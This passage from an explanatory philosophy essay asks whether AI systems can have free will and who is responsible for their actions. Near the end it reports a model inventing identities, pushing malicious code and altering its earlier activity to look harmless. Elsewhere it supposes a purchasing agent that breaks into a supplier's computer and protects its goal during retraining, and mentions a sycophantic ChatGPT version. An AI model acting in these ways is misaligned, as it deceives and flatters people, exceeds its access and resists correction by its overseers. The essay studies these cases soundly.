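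Watson pointed out, however, that people can reject one value only by relying on others. The father relied on his love for his child to revise his end, and that love was presumably another of his ultimate ends. If this is how people revise their ends, a system with several ends might do it too, and only a system with a single end, like the purchasing agent, could not.

A defender of the critique would say that nothing matters to a system without feelings, so it has no values to rely on. This may be true, but then the argument depends mostly on consciousness. The requirement would also exclude some people. Someone who cannot feel guilt or regret may still think carefully about what to live for and change her mind. An incorruptible Luther, who feels a great deal but could never revise his convictions, would also lack strong free will. Anyone who thinks such people choose freely has a reason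 to reject the requirement, though these results are not absurd.

### Whether people ascribe free will to AI

Part of the case for requiring consciousness comes from studies of what ordinary people think. According to the critique, Shepherd's 2015 work found that people ascribe free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. The critique also reports a 2019 study by Nahmias and two colleagues in which such judgements depended on whether a being could feel emotions like guilt and pride.

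More recent research also suggests that most people are doubtful. According to List, the beliefs reported in Astobiza's 2024 study, *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, suggest a "broadly negative" answer. Keshet cites 2026 work by Barabadi and colleagues as evidence that people often see language models as only superficially like agents.

Surveys are evidence about what people mean by free will, though not about whether a machine has it. The results are therefore a problem for List, who says his conditions capture a commonsense understanding. He could reply that people treat consciousness as a sign of agency because the two go together in animals, and that they might stop doing so after more experience of machines that act without feeling. The 2015 and 2019 studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether people would. Familiarity might have the opposite effect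 if people who talk to chatbots every day come to believe the chatbots are conscious.

### The enactivist objection

Other critics think that List's first condition is already too weak. According to enactivists, who hold that minds depend on the way living things maintain themselves, pursuing goals is not enough to make something an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require three things of an autonomous agent:

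- Individuality: it is the product of its own activity. A living cell, for example, continually rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
- Normativity: it generates its own norms or goals. For a living thing, these begin with what it needs to stay alive.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment, instead of merely responding.

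They conclude that large language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model's answers do not build or repair the model, and its goals come from outside it. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", but think it can change what people do more deeply than earlier tools did.

Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner are both agents of a limited kind. The larva swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, and the vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts up when the floor is dusty. Enactivists see more than a difference of degree between them. They hold that the larva can be an agent because its actions keep it alive, but that the vacuum cleaner cannot, since it would not matter to the machine if the floor stayed dirty forever.

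This seems a good explanation of why the larva has something at stake, but it is less helpful about choice. If engineers rebuilt the purchasing agent so that it had to earn its own electricity and repair its own computers, it would be much closer to individuality and might acquire a goal of keeping itself running, but it would not become any better at weighing that goal against others. A bacterium maintains itself and has no free will. Having somebody else pay for its electricity would not make the advisory model's choices any less free.

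The first condition need not exclude people who depend on a ventilator, since their bodies still rebuild themselves in many other ways. The second is harder to apply to a hunger striker, who pursues an end that conflicts with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that people develop norms beyond survival. But if a person's ends can become so independent of her metabolism, it is less clear why a system without a metabolism could not have ends of its own.

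### Goals that come from training

A prompt sets the goal of a particular task, but a model's more lasting aims, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, come mostly from training. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes Martela as saying that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. People also get their first values from others, so the origin of a trained goal does not settle whether it can be the model's own. Philosophers' accounts of ownership, developed for humans, give different answers.

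On the structural accounts, where a goal came from does not affect whether it is the agent's own. If a model wholeheartedly wanted to be moved by its goal of helping people, or had a stable policy of giving that goal weight, the goal would be its own, just as Beth's new love of work is her own according to Frankfurt. But these accounts do require the system to have some such attitude to the goal, and a goal can guide everything a system does without one. If the purchasing agent has no attitude to its goal, it is a wanton, like Greenspan's cat.

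Not all accounts based on origin rule out trained goals. Mele objects to processes that bypass an agent's capacities to control her own mental life. When training begins, the model has no such capacities to bypass. Its early training is more like a child's upbringing than like what the dean did to Beth. Retraining a model that already has stable values and can reflect on them is closer to Beth's case. On Mele's account, a goal might therefore be the model's own if it came from early training, but not if the same goal came from later retraining.

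Kane requires that an agent's own undetermined choices helped to form its character. In reinforcement learning, a model's earlier outputs partly shape its later behaviour, and those outputs may come from random sampling. But computers usually generate random numbers deterministically, and even a truly random output would not be a choice merely because it was random.

| | A trained goal is the system's own if ... | Evidence that would bear on it |
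|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | it wholeheartedly wants this goal to move it | Whether such a preference changes what it does when two goals conflict |
| **Watson** | the goal fits its judgement of what is worth doing | Whether that judgement survives rewording and predicts its behaviour |
| **Bratman** | it has a policy of giving the goal weight | Whether it keeps to the policy in long tasks without reminders |
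| **Mele** | training did not bypass capacities it already had for controlling its values | Tests of its values and capacities before and after retraining |
| **Fischer and Ravizza** | it has taken responsibility for the process behind its actions | Whether it learned from the results of its actions that it is answerable, or merely repeats this |
| **Kane** | its own undetermined choices helped to form the goal | Whether anything in its training was both undetermined and a choice |

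There is better evidence that current models have stable representations than that they stably endorse their goals. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models' representations of places and dates were robust to changes in prompt wording. This bears on whether models have beliefs, not on whether they stand by their goals. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change intended to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. If that change was enough to make the model flatter people, it probably had no firm policy against doing so. But this is one incident, and people's characters can also change after a small intervention, such as a few drinks.

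Asking models whether they endorse their goals would not help much, because developers can train a model to answer "yes". Letting a model influence its own retraining and seeing which goals it tried to keep would be more informative. But the purchasing agent would have a reason to protect its goal even if it did not endorse it, since a future version that did not care about paper would buy less of it. To show that a model endorsed a goal, researchers would need evidence that it kept the goal after considering reasons against it, and that it would have given the goal up if those reasons had been good enough.

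### Who answers for the action

Suppose the purchasing agent cannot find any paper for sale, so it breaks into a supplier's computer and reserves the stock for itself. Keshet would hold the designers, deployers, users and institutions responsible, and the Sharif critique also leaves responsibility with humans. The company could have limited the agent's access, and the developer could have trained it not to use other people's passwords.

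Martela's statements appear to conflict. The Aalto University announcement suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI. But in an interview in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. Martela says that the developer of a drone likewise "still carries the main responsibility".

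The comparison is helpful because one party's blame need not reduce another's. Frankfurt thought that an addict and the person who made him an addict could both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Similarly, if the company had ignored an obvious risk, it would be no less to blame even if the purchasing agent chose freely to break in. Developers who say "the system decided, not us" are therefore making a bad argument, even if the system did decide.

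The law could also give AI systems their own legal status without treating them as moral agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by one's actions. A newborn baby can be a legal person with rights but lacks legal agency because it cannot, for example, sign a contract. Corporations have legal agency, even though philosophers dispute whether they are moral agents. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the high standard for moral agency, but considers individual legal agency for AI a possibility worth exploring, though a controversial one.

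His main reason is that a system's actions may become difficult to trace to any particular human decision. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its tests of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. He adds that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether a company or its developers.

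In these cases, people chose the goal, supplied the tools and set up the tests, so they can still be responsible for carelessness even if they did not foresee exactly what the model would do. Fourie accepts that legal agency should add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. Legal agency would be most useful where many people had each made a small, reasonable decision and none of them was clearly at fault.

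Even then, legal status would achieve little by itself. A corporation can compensate its victims because it owns property, but the purchasing agent spends somebody else's money. A court could order it to pay only if the law also required its owner to fund or insure it. Fourie leaves open what duties and rights such a system should have and what should happen when it breaks the rules. A fine might not deter an agent whose only goal was to buy paper. Its owner could stop it from spending any more by cutting off its access to the bank account, and the agent wouldn't need legal status for that.
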